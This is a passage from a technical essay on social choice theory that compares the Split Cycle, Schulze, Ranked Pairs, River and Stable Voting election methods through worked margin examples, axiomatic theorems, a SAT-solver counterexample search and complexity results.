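| d→b | 17 | b→a→c→d | 3 | yes |
| c→b | 9 | b→a→c | 5 | yes |
| a→c | 7 | c→b→a | 5 | yes |
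| b→a | 5 | a→c→b | 7 | no |
| c→d | 3 | d→b→a→c | 5 | no |
| d→a | 1 | a→c→d | 3 | no |

The two definitions agree. Any cycle that contains a win x→y consists of that win and a return path from y to x. The win has the smallest margin in the cycle, possibly tied, exactly when every win on the return path is at least as strong. So the two-step procedure discards x→y exactly when some return path is at least as strong as x's margin over y, which means that S(y,x) is at least that margin. Otherwise the win counts as a defeat.

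Holliday and Pacuit's formal definition requires x's margin over y to exceed the weakest link of every cycle that contains both x and y, even if the cycle doesn't use the win x→y. This is no stricter than requiring the margin to exceed S(y,x). Every such cycle includes a path from y to x that is at least as strong as the cycle's weakest link, so S(y,x) is at least as large as that link.

They compare the rule to sports in which a player has to win by two. If no cycle contains both x and y, any win is enough for a defeat. Otherwise x has to win by more than n, where n is the smallest number for which no cycle made up of wins by more than n contains both candidates. In the 21-voter example, n is 5 for a and c, so a defeats c by winning by 7. For d and a, n is 3, so d doesn't defeat a by winning by 1. Cycles that don't contain both candidates don't affect the pair's threshold.

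Split Cycle is also close to Condorcet's instruction to throw out the smallest majorities one after another. Go through the wins from the weakest up, taking equally strong wins together, and delete each one that still lies in a cycle. This deletes the same wins as Split Cycle:

- If a win is the weakest in some cycle, the rest of that cycle is still there when its turn comes, so the procedure deletes it.
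- If the procedure deletes a win because of some cycle, that cycle can't contain a weaker win, because the procedure would already have deleted the weaker one.

The only change to Condorcet's wording is that wins outside every cycle are kept. In the 15-voter election, this preserves the three narrow wins against d, the Condorcet loser. Only c→a is discarded, so a wins.

### Why someone is always undefeated

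Split Cycle defeats never form a cycle. Every defeat is a win, so a cycle of defeats would be a majority cycle, and the first step would have marked its weakest win. That win would then not be a defeat, which contradicts the assumption that the cycle consists of defeats.

At least one candidate is therefore undefeated. As with the Schulze method, if we keep moving from a candidate to one who defeats them, we can never return to an earlier candidate, so we must end at a winner.

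Unlike Schulze defeats, Split Cycle defeats need not be transitive. In the 21-voter example, a defeats c and c defeats b, but a doesn't defeat b, since b beats a by 5. Holliday and Pacuit point out that the same thing happens in sports, where one team can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third.

A losing candidate therefore need not be defeated by a winner. In an election modeled on one of theirs, d beats c by 12, c beats b by 10, b beats a by 8, a beats c by 6, and both a and b beat d by 4. Only d→c, c→b and b→a survive as defeats, so d is the sole winner. But only c defeats b, and b beats d head-to-head. We can always trace a loser back to a winner through a chain of defeats, as the search above does, but the chain may have several steps. The Schulze method also elects d, but under it d defeats all three rivals.

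### Every Schulze winner is a Split Cycle winner

Suppose that y doesn't win under Split Cycle. Then some x has a margin over y that exceeds S(y,x). The direct win is itself a path from x to y, so S(x,y) is at least as large as the margin:

S(x,y) ≥ margin of x over y > S(y,x)

So x defeats y under the Schulze method too. Every Split Cycle defeat is therefore a Schulze defeat, and every Schulze winner is also a Split Cycle winner, which makes the Schulze method a refinement of Split Cycle. If Split Cycle has only one winner, the Schulze method elects the same candidate.

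In the 21-voter example, the Schulze method adds three defeats to the three that both rules accept. Two of them, a over b and d over c, reverse head-to-head results but don't affect the outcome, because b and c are already out. The third, d over a, decides the election. Split Cycle rejects this defeat because d beats a directly by only 1, while the return path a→c→d has a strength of 3. The Schulze method accepts it because the path d→b→a has a strength of 5, which is stronger than any path from a to d.

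### Immunity

The idea behind Split Cycle appeared before its name, in a 2002 paper by Jobst Heitzig that treats majorities as arguments for and against candidates. A win of x against y is an argument against electing y. A return path from y to x counters the argument, because if every win on the path were a defeat, a defeat of y by x would complete a cycle. A candidate has *immunity to binary arguments* if return paths counter every such argument against them.

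Heitzig applied this requirement separately to every share of the voters above one half. If a majority of a given size prefers x to y, then y needs a return path to x on which every majority is at least that large. The Split Cycle winners are exactly the candidates who meet the requirement at every size, which means they have a return path at least as strong as the loss for each loss they suffer.

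However, Heitzig didn't propose that rule in 2002. According to Holliday and Pacuit, he built rules, including the Schulze method, only on a more demanding condition called *strong immunity*. A Schulze winner has to answer every chain of wins with a chain at least as strong, while a Split Cycle winner has to answer only direct wins. In the 21-voter example, a can answer d's direct win but not the chain d→b→a.

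Versions of Split Cycle appeared twice on the Election-Methods mailing list. In 2000, Steve Eppley described a "Beatpath Criterion Method" there, which Holliday and Pacuit identify as Split Cycle with winning votes in place of margins. In a 2004 post, Heitzig defined a set of "immune" candidates, but he required the return path to be stronger than the loss, while Split Cycle requires it only to be at least as strong. Holliday and Pacuit learned of both posts after writing their own papers.

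If all wins have different strengths, it doesn't matter whether cancelling a win requires a stronger return path or one at least as strong. A return path from y to x can't contain the win x→y, so its weakest link is another win, with a different strength. When strengths are equal, requiring a stronger path can leave nobody to elect. In a cycle of three wins by 6, each candidate has a return path of strength 6, which only equals the strength of their loss, so all three losses stand.

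The nine-voter election from the previous section shows the same problem with actual ballots. In it, b beats c by 5, d beats a by 3, and the other four wins have a margin of 1. Candidate b loses to a by 1, and both of its return paths, b→d→a and b→c→d→a, also have a strength of 1. Candidate d is in the same position against b and c. Under Split Cycle, b and d both win. If return paths had to be stronger than the losses, no candidate would win, because b and d would be eliminated along with a and c, which are already out because of their larger losses.

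### Can a chain of wins defeat anyone?

Holliday and Pacuit hold that x should eliminate y only if x beats y. Their example has six candidates, four of whom matter for the argument. Candidate a beats f, f beats e, e beats d, and d beats f, all by 4, while d beats a by 2. The path a→f→e→d has strength 4, so a defeats d under the Schulze method.

They find this hard to explain to d's supporters. Candidate d won against a, and only a's relation to f and e counts against d, though neither f nor e defeats d. The wins d→f, f→e and e→d form a cycle with equal margins, so Split Cycle discards all three. It eliminates only f, because a's win against f is stronger than f's path back to a.

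We can also use the same margins to defend the Schulze method. Suppose these four are the only candidates, and a and e tie. Then a loses only once, by 2, while d, e and f each lose a matchup by 4. Minimax and the Schulze method both elect a, and it isn't obvious that a is a worse choice than d. Split Cycle leaves a, d and e as possible winners.

A defender of indirect defeat can also ask why, under Split Cycle, a's path to d is strong enough to cancel d's win over a but can't make a defeat d. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, give a reason for this asymmetry. If every win on a path from a to d were a defeat, then d couldn't also defeat a without creating a cycle of defeats. Concluding that a defeats d requires the further assumption that defeat is transitive.

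Much of the dispute therefore depends on what a defeat means. If "x defeats y" means that the voters collectively judge x to be better than y, transitivity is hard to give up. If it means that x has a claim against y that y can't answer, there is less reason to expect transitivity.

Transitivity also has practical advantages, because it ensures that every loser loses to some winner and that the defeats determine at least part of the ranking below first place. Without it, explaining a result can be as awkward as in Holliday and Pacuit's example. In the election where d was the sole winner of Split Cycle, b's supporters would learn that b beat the winner and that the candidate who eliminated b had lost to the winner.

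The other main advantage of indirect defeats is that they leave fewer ties. Ties under the Schulze method become vanishingly rare as the number of voters grows, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of Split Cycle. In the 21-voter example, a and d tie even though all six margins are different. A lottery would give them equal chances, while a runoff would elect d by 11 to 10 if nobody changed their mind.

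Holliday and Pacuit reply that a tiebreaker doesn't have to count as a defeat. A candidate who loses a lottery doesn't get the office, but nobody has to claim that the voters rejected that candidate in favor of the winner. They also argue that the Schulze method is often more decisive because it eliminates a candidate who should have stayed in. This argument depends on what happens when candidates or voters join an election. But Schulze's concern about leaders chosen by lot still applies to an organization that needs one winner from one round of voting.

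### Irrelevant alternatives

Holliday and Pacuit also have a more formal objection to indirect defeat, which starts from Kenneth Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). IIA requires that if x defeats y in one election, and each voter ranks x against y the same way in a second election, then x also defeats y in the second.

They reject this requirement as too strong. Suppose three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Majorities put a above b and b above c, and there is no cycle, so a should defeat b. Now suppose the second voter swaps a and c, giving b, c, a. Every voter still ranks a and b in the same order, but the ballots now form a symmetric cycle. If a still defeats b, then by symmetry b defeats c and c defeats a, so every candidate is defeated. Holliday and Pacuit use "Fallacy of IIA" for the mistake of ignoring how other candidates affect the standard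 for a defeat. They compare this standard to the one for tallness, since whether someone counts as tall depends on who else is in the comparison.

*Weak IIA*, which Baigent proposed in 1987, avoids this problem. If x defeats y in one election, and every voter ranks x and y the same way in a second election, then y must not defeat x there, though x need not defeat y.

In the six-candidate example, suppose every voter moves a and d to the top of their ballot, without changing the order of the two, and lists the other four alphabetically below. Then d still beats a by 2, and there are no cycles, so d should defeat a. By weak IIA, a can't defeat d in the original election, but under the Schulze method it does.

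The 21-voter example shows the reversal more directly. Under the Schulze method, d defeats a because the strongest path from d to a has strength 5, while the strongest path from a to d has strength 3. If every voter moves b to the bottom, all 21 still rank a and d as before, but the path d→b→a disappears. The strongest path from d to a is now the direct win by 1, while a→c→d still has strength 3, so a defeats d. Under Split Cycle, neither a nor d defeats the other in either election. Candidate d does stop being a winner in the second election, but only because c now defeats d.

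Someone who accepts indirect defeat can answer that moving b removed some evidence for d over a, since 19 voters originally preferred d to b and 13 preferred b to a. Split Cycle also uses comparisons with other candidates, to determine which wins to discard. The disagreement is over whether these comparisons can only weaken a candidate's claim to defeat another or can also create such a claim.

Weak IIA has its own drawback, because it conflicts with producing a full ranking in which only tied candidates share a place. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that give such a ranking among at least three candidates. If a rule of this kind satisfies IIA and the *Pareto* condition, that x defeats y whenever every voter prefers x to y, then one voter is a dictator, whose preference always decides. Baigent found that when weak IIA replaces IIA and there are at least four candidates, some voter still has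 a veto, meaning that if this voter prefers x to y, y never defeats x.

Giving up the ranking while keeping full IIA doesn't solve the problem either. Blau and Deb showed in 1977 that when there are at least as many candidates as voters, some voter has a veto under any rule that satisfies IIA, treats candidates equally, never penalizes extra support, and never produces a cycle of defeats. Split Cycle avoids both results by weakening IIA and giving up the ranking.

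These theorems don't show that transitivity alone is incompatible with weak IIA. With an odd number of voters and complete ballots, suppose x defeats y whenever x has a path to y and y has no path back. These defeats are transitive, and each requires a direct win, so weak IIA holds. But this rule elects the entire Schwartz set, which contains all four candidates in the 21-voter example.

### The most decisive rule under Coherent IIA

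Holliday and Pacuit replace IIA with a condition that allows for cycles. Suppose x defeats y, and a second election differs from the first only in these ways:

- The same voters take part, and each ranks x against y as before.
- Candidates other than x and y may be missing.
- Wins other than x's win against y may be smaller or absent, but no win is new or larger.

*Coherent IIA* requires x to defeat y in the second election too. None of these changes creates a new cycle or strengthens an old one, so the case for x defeating y should be no weaker than before. Split Cycle satisfies the condition because x's margin over y stays the same and no return path becomes stronger.

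Coherent IIA implies weak IIA. Suppose x defeated y in one election and y defeated x in another, although each voter ranked the two the same way in both. Removing all other candidates would turn both elections into the same two-candidate contest, in which x and y would have to defeat each other, which is impossible.

They combine Coherent IIA with five more familiar conditions:

- *Anonymity and neutrality:* the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
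- *Availability:* someone is always undefeated.
- *Upward homogeneity:* replacing each voter with two copies never cancels a defeat.
- *Monotonicity with two candidates:* if x defeats y, x still does so after a voter moves x up.
- *Neutral reversal:* adding a ballot together with its reverse changes no defeats.

They prove that Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that satisfies all six conditions, meaning that if any such rule lets x defeat y, so does Split Cycle.

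We can follow the proof by asking whether such a rule could let d defeat a in the 21-voter example. Remove b, and let the 21 voters keep their views on d against a but otherwise vote as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 each | d, a, c; a, c, d; c, d, a |
| 3 each | c, a, d; d, c, a; a, d, c |

Now d beats a, a beats c, and c beats d, each by 11 to 10. Compared with the original election, b is missing, a's margin over c has fallen from 7 to 1, and c's margin over d has fallen from 3 to 1. By Coherent IIA, if d defeated a in the original election, d still does. But replacing d with a, a with c, and c with d on every ballot produces the same set of ballots, so by anonymity and neutrality, a also defeats c and c defeats d. Every candidate is then defeated, which contradicts availability. So no rule that meets the conditions can have d defeat a in the original election.

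The general proof works the same way. If Split Cycle discards a win, that win belongs to a cycle in which every other win is at least as strong. Shrinking all the wins in this cycle to the same size gives a symmetric cycle. Doubling the electorate and adding reversed pairs provide enough voters to construct it.

Coherent IIA is mostly what rules out indirect defeat. If x defeats y, x must still defeat y when all other candidates are removed, and in a two-candidate election x can defeat y only by winning. Someone who thinks that a chain of majority wins can defeat a candidate will therefore reject Coherent IIA. The theorem is more useful against rules that satisfy Coherent IIA but leave more candidates undefeated, because it shows that they could be more decisive without violating any of the six conditions.

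### Two conditions that single out Split Cycle

The six conditions limit how many defeats a rule can declare, but they don't require it to declare any. A rule on which nobody ever defeats anyone satisfies all of them. To exclude such rules, Ding and colleagues add two conditions:

- *Coherent Defeat:* if x wins against y and there is no majority path from y back to x, then x defeats y.
- *Positive Involvement in Defeat:* if x doesn't defeat y, adding a voter who ranks y above x doesn't make x defeat y.

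They prove that any rule with these two properties accepts every defeat that Split Cycle accepts. Together with the earlier theorem, this implies that Split Cycle is the only rule that satisfies all eight conditions.

Candidate a's defeat of c in the 21-voter example illustrates the proof. a's margin over c is 7, and c's strongest return path has a strength of 5. Adding five voters who rank the candidates in the order c, a, b, d reduces a's margin over c to 2, but it also lowers the margins of b and d over a by 5 each. b and a then tie, and a beats d by 4. No candidate now beats a, so c has no return path, and a defeats c by Coherent Defeat.

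We now remove the five voters one at a time. Each ranked c above a, so by Positive Involvement in Defeat, adding that voter couldn't have made a defeat c if a didn't already. So a defeated c in the original election. The argument works because a's margin over c is larger than the strength of the return path, so a still beats c once all the return paths are gone.

In general, one has to find ballots that rank the losing candidate y above x but still weaken every return path quickly enough. Ding and colleagues do this by choosing a set of wins, none of them unnecessary, whose removal would cut every return path. No two wins in such a set are consecutive, so a single ballot can oppose all of them and still rank y above x.

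Each of the three less familiar conditions is necessary, since dropping any one of them admits another rule:

- *Without Coherent IIA*, a rule can accept every Split Cycle defeat and add more. For example, x could also defeat y whenever x beats y and has at least as large a margin as y against every other candidate.
- *Without Coherent Defeat*, a rule can let x defeat y only when x's margin over y is larger than any margin y has over anyone. If x beats y by 2, y beats z by 4, and x and z tie, then y remains undefeated even though there is no cycle.
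- *Without Positive Involvement in Defeat*, a rule can ignore the first win when it rates a return path. If b beats a by 3, a beats c by 1 and c beats b by 5, the path a→c→b then counts as 5, and a survives. A new voter who ranks c, a, b turns the contest between a and c into a tie. The path disappears, and b defeats a, although the new voter preferred a to b.

The Schulze method satisfies Coherent Defeat, because even a win by 1 is enough for a defeat when the loser has no path back to the winner. It violates Coherent IIA, as removing b from the 21-voter example shows, and Ding and colleagues report that it also violates Positive Involvement in Defeat.

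Their result extends to ballots with ties, with two adjustments. Adding a voter who ranks all candidates equally must not change any defeats, and replacing each voter with two copies must not create new ones. The second adjustment is needed because ties can produce a mix of odd and even margins, whereas ballots without ties make all margins odd or all even. In a mix, a win by 2 can occur alongside a return path of strength 1, and the next voter who ranks y above x may make the two equal before the path has disappeared. Doubling the electorate makes every margin even, so the argument can proceed as before.

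## Locking in wins from the strongest down: Ranked Pairs, River and Stable Voting

In the 21-voter example, Split Cycle leaves two winners, a and d, and the Schulze method narrows the choice to d. Ranked Pairs, River and Stable Voting also choose from the Split Cycle winners and usually leave only one. Ding and colleagues describe all four methods as ways of breaking ties between those winners. In this example, River also elects d, but Ranked Pairs and Stable Voting elect a.

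### Ranked Pairs

Nicolaus Tideman proposed Ranked Pairs in 1987. The rule starts with an empty graph and goes through the wins from strongest to weakest. It *locks in* each win by adding it to the graph as an arrow, unless the win would close a cycle with wins already there. The winner is the candidate with no incoming arrow at the end.

In the 21-voter example, the rule locks in d→b (17), c→b (9) and a→c (7). It then skips b→a (5) because a→c→b already leads from a to b. It locks in c→d (3) and skips d→a (1) because a→c→d leads from a to d. The locked wins put the candidates in the order a, c, d, b, so a wins.

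When no margins are tied, Ranked Pairs always gives a complete ranking like this one. For any two candidates, it has either locked in the win between them or skipped that win because a chain of locked wins already led from the loser to the winner. Either way, the locked wins determine which of the two ranks higher.

Split Cycle discards c→d because it is the weakest win in the cycle a→c→d→b→a. Ranked Pairs keeps c→d because it has already discarded b→a, another win in that cycle. With c→d in the graph, d has an incoming arrow and can't win.

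Split Cycle lets b→a protect d from c even though it discards b→a. A defender of Ranked Pairs can object to this, because Ranked Pairs lets a win protect a candidate only if the win has already been locked in. Skipping one win can therefore allow a later one to be locked in. A defender of Split Cycle can answer that b→a is still a fact about the ballots, even if it isn't strong enough to eliminate a.

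### The stack condition

Ranked Pairs can also be defined in terms of path strength. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that the Ranked Pairs rankings are exactly the rankings they called *stacks*. In the form that Holliday and Pacuit give, a ranking is a stack if, whenever x ranks above y, there is a path from x to y on which each candidate ranks above the next and every margin is at least as large as y's margin over x. If x beats y directly, that win is enough, because y's margin over x is negative.

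The ranking a, c, d, b is a stack. Only two wins go against it, b→a by 5 and d→a by 1, and each is weaker than a path in the opposite direction. The path a→c→b has strength 7, and the path a→c→d has strength 3.

The Schulze ranking of the same election, d, a, c, b, isn't a stack. It puts d above c, although c beats d by 3. The path d→b→a→c is at least as strong as that win, but its step from b to a goes up the ranking. The only path from d to c that goes down the ranking at every step is d→a→c, with strength 1. So Ranked Pairs also overrides a win only when there is a path at least as strong in the other direction, but that path must go down the final ranking at every step.

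The equivalence has a short proof in each direction.

- *Every Ranked Pairs ranking is a stack.* Suppose x ranks above y although y beats x. The rule must have skipped y→x, which it does only if locked wins already form a path from x to y. It locked those wins in earlier, so they are at least as strong as y→x, and every locked win goes down the ranking.
- *Every stack is a Ranked Pairs ranking.* If several wins are equally strong, take the ones that agree with the stack first. As long as all the locked wins agree with the stack, another win that agrees can't close a cycle, so the rule locks it in. When the rule reaches a win y→x that disagrees, the stack condition supplies a path from x down to y. Its wins are at least as strong as y→x and agree with the stack, so the rule has already locked them in and must skip y→x.

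The winner w is at the top of a stack, so for every y who beats w, some path from w to y is at least as strong as y's win over w. This makes w immune, so Ranked Pairs refines Split Cycle.

The rest of the ranking is also consistent with Split Cycle. If x defeats y under Split Cycle, no Ranked Pairs ranking can put y above x, because the stack condition would then give a path from y back to x at least as strong as x's win. In all three Split Cycle defeats in the example (d→b, c→b and a→c), the winner ranks above the loser.

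### River

Like Ranked Pairs, River goes through the wins from strongest to weakest and skips any win that would close a cycle. River also skips a win if the losing candidate already has an incoming arrow. Jobst Heitzig described the method in a mailing-list post in 2004, and Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) treated it formally in *The River Method*. They wanted a rule that people could carry out by hand and whose result would be easy to justify.

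The table compares the two rules on the 21-voter example.

| Win | Margin | Ranked Pairs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| d→b | 17 | adds it | adds it |
| c→b | 9 | adds it | skips it: b already has an incoming arrow |
| a→c | 7 | adds it | adds it |
| b→a | 5 | skips it: closes a cycle with a→c→b | adds it |
| c→d | 3 | adds it | skips it: closes a cycle with d→b→a→c |
| d→a | 1 | skips it: closes a cycle with a→c→d | skips it: a already has an incoming arrow |

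River elects d. The results differ because River leaves out c→b, since another arrow already rules out b. Without c→b, there is no chain from a to b, so River can add b→a, which rules out a.

When no margins are tied, River always leaves exactly one candidate without an incoming arrow. At least one such candidate exists because the graph has no cycles. Suppose there were two, x and y, and x beat y. Since y has no incoming arrow, River could have skipped x→y only because a chain already led from y to x, but then x would have an incoming arrow. With m candidates, the graph therefore has m − 1 arrows, one into each losing candidate. Following the arrows backward from any candidate leads to the winner, so the graph is a tree with the winner at its root.

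The same reasoning shows that the winner w is immune. Suppose a candidate y beats w. Since w never gets an incoming arrow, River can only have skipped y→w because a chain of arrows already led from w to y. These arrows came earlier in the order, so each is at least as strong as y→w. This chain is the return path, and it is still in the tree at the end.

If someone objects that a majority prefers another candidate to the winner, we can therefore reply with the tree's path from the winner to that candidate. In the example, only c's supporters can object this way, since c beats d by 3. The reply is the path d→b→a→c, which consists of wins by 17, 5 and 7.

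Ranked Pairs also produces a graph that contains every return path its winner needs. But this graph can have an arrow between every pair of candidates, and Döring, Brill and Heitzig give an example with 14 candidates in which it is hard to pick out the right paths without a computer. A Ranked Pairs winner also has a small enough tree. The three arrows a→c, c→b and c→d supply the return paths for both objections to a. River's advantage is that it produces the tree without a further search.

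The tree shows that the winner can answer every objection, but a losing candidate may be able to do so too. For example, b→a rules out candidate a, although a has the stronger return path a→c→b and is just as immune as d.

The tree isn't a ranking either. In this election it is the single chain d→b→a→c, yet c beats b by 9 and defeats b under Split Cycle. The paths in the tree also aren't always the strongest ones. If w beats v by 10 and r by 5, and r beats v by 12, the tree is w→r→v. Its path from w to v has a strength of 5, half that of w's direct win.

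### Simple Stable Voting

The third approach removes candidates instead of wins. Its simplest version is *Simple Stable Voting*, which *Stable Voting* defines alongside the full method. If there is only one candidate, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the method lists every ordered pair of candidates (x, y) by x's margin over y, from largest to smallest and including negative margins. The winner is the x in the first pair for which x would win, by the same rule, if y were removed from the ballots.

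Holliday and colleagues compare this definition to that of instant runoff, which can also be defined in terms of smaller elections. Instant runoff always removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, while Simple Stable Voting tries removing each candidate in turn.

With two candidates, the rule is majority voting. With three candidates in a cycle and no tied margins, it elects the one with the smallest loss. Among a, b and c in the 21-voter example, b beats a by 5, a beats c by 7, and c beats b by 9. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so each wins only after the rival who beats them is removed. The pairs that qualify are therefore (a, b), (c, a) and (b, c), with margins of −5, −7 and −9. The pair (a, b) comes first on the list, so a wins.

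The list must include negative margins because no pair with a positive margin qualifies in such a cycle. *Stable Voting* gives a real example, the 2007 election in the Govan ward of Glasgow, where Dornan beat Flanagan by 602, Flanagan beat Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. The rule passes over all three wins and elects Dornan at the fourth pair, Dornan against Hunter, whose margin is −21.

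With four candidates, there are twelve pairs, but it isn't necessary to check them all. Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026), in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*, organize the calculation by the candidate removed. When no margins are tied, each removal produces one winner and therefore one pair that qualifies. In the 21-voter example, these are the four pairs:

| Candidate removed | Winner among the other three | Winner's margin over the removed candidate |
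|---|---|---|
| a | c, who beats b and d | −7 |
| b | a, with the smallest loss in a cycle (to d by 1) | −5 |
| c | d, who beats a and b | −3 |
| d | a, with the smallest loss in a cycle (to b by 5) | −1 |

The largest of the four margins is −1, so Simple Stable Voting elects a.

The idea behind the rule is that if x would win without y, and x also beats y, then y's presence is no reason for x to lose. If several candidates have such a claim to win, the rule favors the one with the largest margin. But this doesn't justify a's victory in the example, because a would win without d but loses to d. Here the rule relies on the weaker idea that a came closest to having a valid claim.

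*Stable Voting* acknowledges the gap. According to the paper, winning without y gives x no claim if y's head-to-head win over x counts as a defeat under Split Cycle. The full version of the method includes this restriction.

### The search for a counterexample

The definition of Simple Stable Voting doesn't involve cycles or paths, yet Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that, in elections without tied margins, it never elects a candidate whom Split Cycle rules out. Several research groups looked for a counterexample by hand and with large random samples, but for several years nobody could find one.

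In 2025, Holliday and colleagues proved the conjecture for up to six candidates and refuted it for seven or more. Their argument for up to four candidates is short. Suppose that the conjecture holds for smaller elections, that Simple Stable Voting elects a because of the pair (a, b), and that some candidate defeats a under Split Cycle.

1. The candidate who defeats a must be b. Any other candidate would still defeat a after b's removal, since removing b can only destroy return paths. But a wins the smaller election without b, so nobody defeats a there.
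2. So b beats a, by some margin t, and the pair (a, b) appears on the list at −t. Let a₁ be the winner when a is removed. The pair (a₁, a) also qualifies, and it must come later on the list than (a, b), because otherwise the rule would elect a₁. So a beats a₁ by more than t.
3. Repeat the step. If a₂ is the winner when a₁ is removed, a₁ beats a₂ by more than t, and so on. This gives a chain of wins from a, all stronger than t.
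4. With finitely many candidates, the chain must eventually reach b or return to an earlier candidate. If it reaches b, it is a return path strong enough to cancel b's win, so b doesn't defeat a. If it returns to a, then a wins a smaller election that still includes b, so a has a strong enough return path there. Both outcomes contradict the assumption.

The remaining possibility is that the chain returns to a₁ or a later candidate. A cycle needs at least three candidates, so this case requires at least five: a, b, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The researchers rule it out for exactly five candidates with a further argument that doesn't extend to more.

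For six and seven candidates, they used a *SAT solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds true-or-false values that satisfy it or proves there are none. Some variables in their formula stand for statements such as "a's margin over b is larger than c's over d". Others record who wins under Simple Stable Voting in each subset of the candidates, and who can reach whom through wins above a given strength. The formula requires that candidate 1 wins under Simple Stable Voting and isn't a Split Cycle winner.

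With six candidates, the solver proved in half a second that no values satisfy the formula. With seven, it found a counterexample in 73 seconds on a laptop. In that counterexample, Simple Stable Voting elects candidate a, even though b defeats a under Split Cycle and the Split Cycle winners are b, c and d. There are about 2 × 10²² essentially different elections with seven candidates and no tied margins, too many to check one by one.

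The counterexample extends to more candidates by adding one who loses to everybody, with a's win over the newcomer larger than any other margin. Since that pair comes first on the list and a wins without the newcomer, a still wins. The newcomer has no wins and so creates no return path, which means b still defeats a.

Simple Stable Voting can conflict with Split Cycle even when Split Cycle elects a single candidate. With seven candidates, the solver found that every counterexample has more than one Split Cycle winner. With eight, it found an election where Split Cycle elects only g, who defeats a, but Simple Stable Voting elects a. The Schulze method, Ranked Pairs and River refine Split Cycle, so they must all elect g in that election.

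The team listed more than 9.8 million counterexamples with seven candidates in 19 days and was still finding new ones at the same rate. The counterexamples occur in 115 of the 456 possible patterns of wins among seven candidates. But 9.8 million is a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10²² elections, and the failure of the earlier random searches suggests that counterexamples are very rare.

### Stable Voting

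Stable Voting follows the same procedure but considers a pair (x, y) only if x is a Split Cycle winner in the current election. This condition applies again in each smaller election. The winner is therefore immune by definition.

The rule always has a winner under this restriction. Split Cycle defeats never form a cycle, so at least one candidate y defeats nobody. Whoever wins after y is removed is undefeated in the smaller election. Putting y back adds no defeat by y, and any new return paths through y can cancel other defeats but not create them. The same candidate is therefore still undefeated in the full election, so at least one pair qualifies.

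In the 21-voter example, only pairs that start with a or d count. The first of these to qualify is again (a, d), at −1, so Stable Voting also elects a. With up to six candidates and no tied margins, the two versions always agree, because the restriction never excludes the candidate who would win without it. For such elections, Holliday and colleagues suggest explaining the simple version to voters but calculating the result with the full version, because the available program for the full version is faster. Stablevoting.org has run hundreds of polls with the full version.

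The recursive definition makes both versions hard to compute. A direct calculation finds the winner for every subset of the candidates, and 30 candidates have more than a billion subsets. According to Dickey and colleagues, this limits the method to about 25 to 30 candidates in practice. Holliday and colleagues had left open whether a much faster algorithm exists. In July 2026, Dickey and colleagues proved that finding the winner is *PSPACE-complete* for both versions. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and it has no fast algorithm unless all of those problems do.

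They prove it by translating logical puzzles into elections. Each puzzle is to decide whether a statement like "for some value of x₁, whatever the value of x₂, the following formula is true" holds. Each variable becomes two candidates, one for *true* and one for *false*, and removing one represents choosing a value. The order of the margins determines whether one good choice is enough or both choices must work. Further candidates check the formula once every variable has a value, and others prevent removals that don't correspond to a legal choice. Candidate C wins if the statement is true, and candidate D wins if it is false. No margins are tied, so ties aren't the source of the difficulty.

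Simple features of the graph, such as how many opponents a candidate beats, can't replace the calculation. Dickey and colleagues show a 15-candidate election in which the Simple Stable Voting winner beats only one opponent, while a losing candidate beats ten. Computing time won't matter in a club election with eight candidates, but members might still find the result hard to check. With Ranked Pairs and River they can inspect a graph, and with Stable Voting they can inspect a series of smaller elections.

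### Tied margins

Ranked Pairs, River and both versions of Stable Voting depend on the order of the wins, so they need a rule for ordering wins that are equally strong. One option is a *fixed tiebreaker*, which puts these wins in an order chosen in advance.

In the nine-voter election used earlier to illustrate ties, this order determines the winner. There, b beats c by 5, d beats a by 3, and a→b, a→c, b→d and c→d all have a margin of 1. Ranked Pairs and River both start by adding b→c and d→a. If they take the four equal wins in alphabetical order, they add a→b next. This completes the chain d→a→b→c, so d wins under both rules. If they use reverse alphabetical order, they add c→d next, which completes the chain b→c→d→a, and b wins.

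An alphabetical tiebreaker favors some candidates because of their names. Zavist and Tideman proposed taking the order from one designated voter's ballot instead, as *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) describes, but this gives that voter extra influence. No rule that always elects exactly one candidate without using chance can fully avoid this kind of unfairness, because when two voters disagree about two candidates, it cannot treat both voters equally and both candidates equally.

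The other option is *parallel-universe tiebreaking*, which elects everyone who wins under at least one tiebreaker. In the nine-voter election, the winners are then b and d under both Ranked Pairs and River, as they are under Split Cycle and the Schulze method. Parallel-universe tiebreaking treats all voters and candidates equally, but it sometimes leaves several winners.

Picking one of the possible orders at random gives these winners unequal chances, whereas drawing lots between them would give equal ones. The four equal wins have 24 possible orders. Under Ranked Pairs, 15 of them elect b and nine elect d. Under River, 16 elect b and eight elect d. Someone who wants b and d to have equal chances must draw lots between the candidates, or use ballots as Schulze does.

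For Simple Stable Voting, the treatment of ties also affects whether the winner is immune. The simplest approach elects the x of every qualifying pair tied for the highest margin. Yifeng Ding found elections with five candidates where this elects someone whom Split Cycle rules out. With parallel-universe tiebreaking, the guarantee for up to six candidates still holds. Ordering tied wins can turn some of them into Split Cycle defeats but can't cancel any existing defeat, so a candidate undefeated under some tiebreaker was already undefeated before it.

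Parallel-universe tiebreaking can require a lot of computation. Ten equally strong wins already have 3,628,800 possible orders. Brill and Fischer proved in 2012 that, for Ranked Pairs, deciding whether a given candidate x wins under some tiebreaker is *NP-complete*. A "yes" answer is easy to check because, given a ranking with x at the top, we can quickly test whether it is a stack. But there is no polynomial-time method for finding such a ranking unless P = NP. Finding just *one* Ranked Pairs winner is easy, since any tiebreaker will do.

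### River under every tiebreaker

Two works on River give polynomial-time methods for finding every candidate who wins under some tiebreaker. River therefore avoids the difficulty that Ranked Pairs has with this problem, even though the two rules are very similar.

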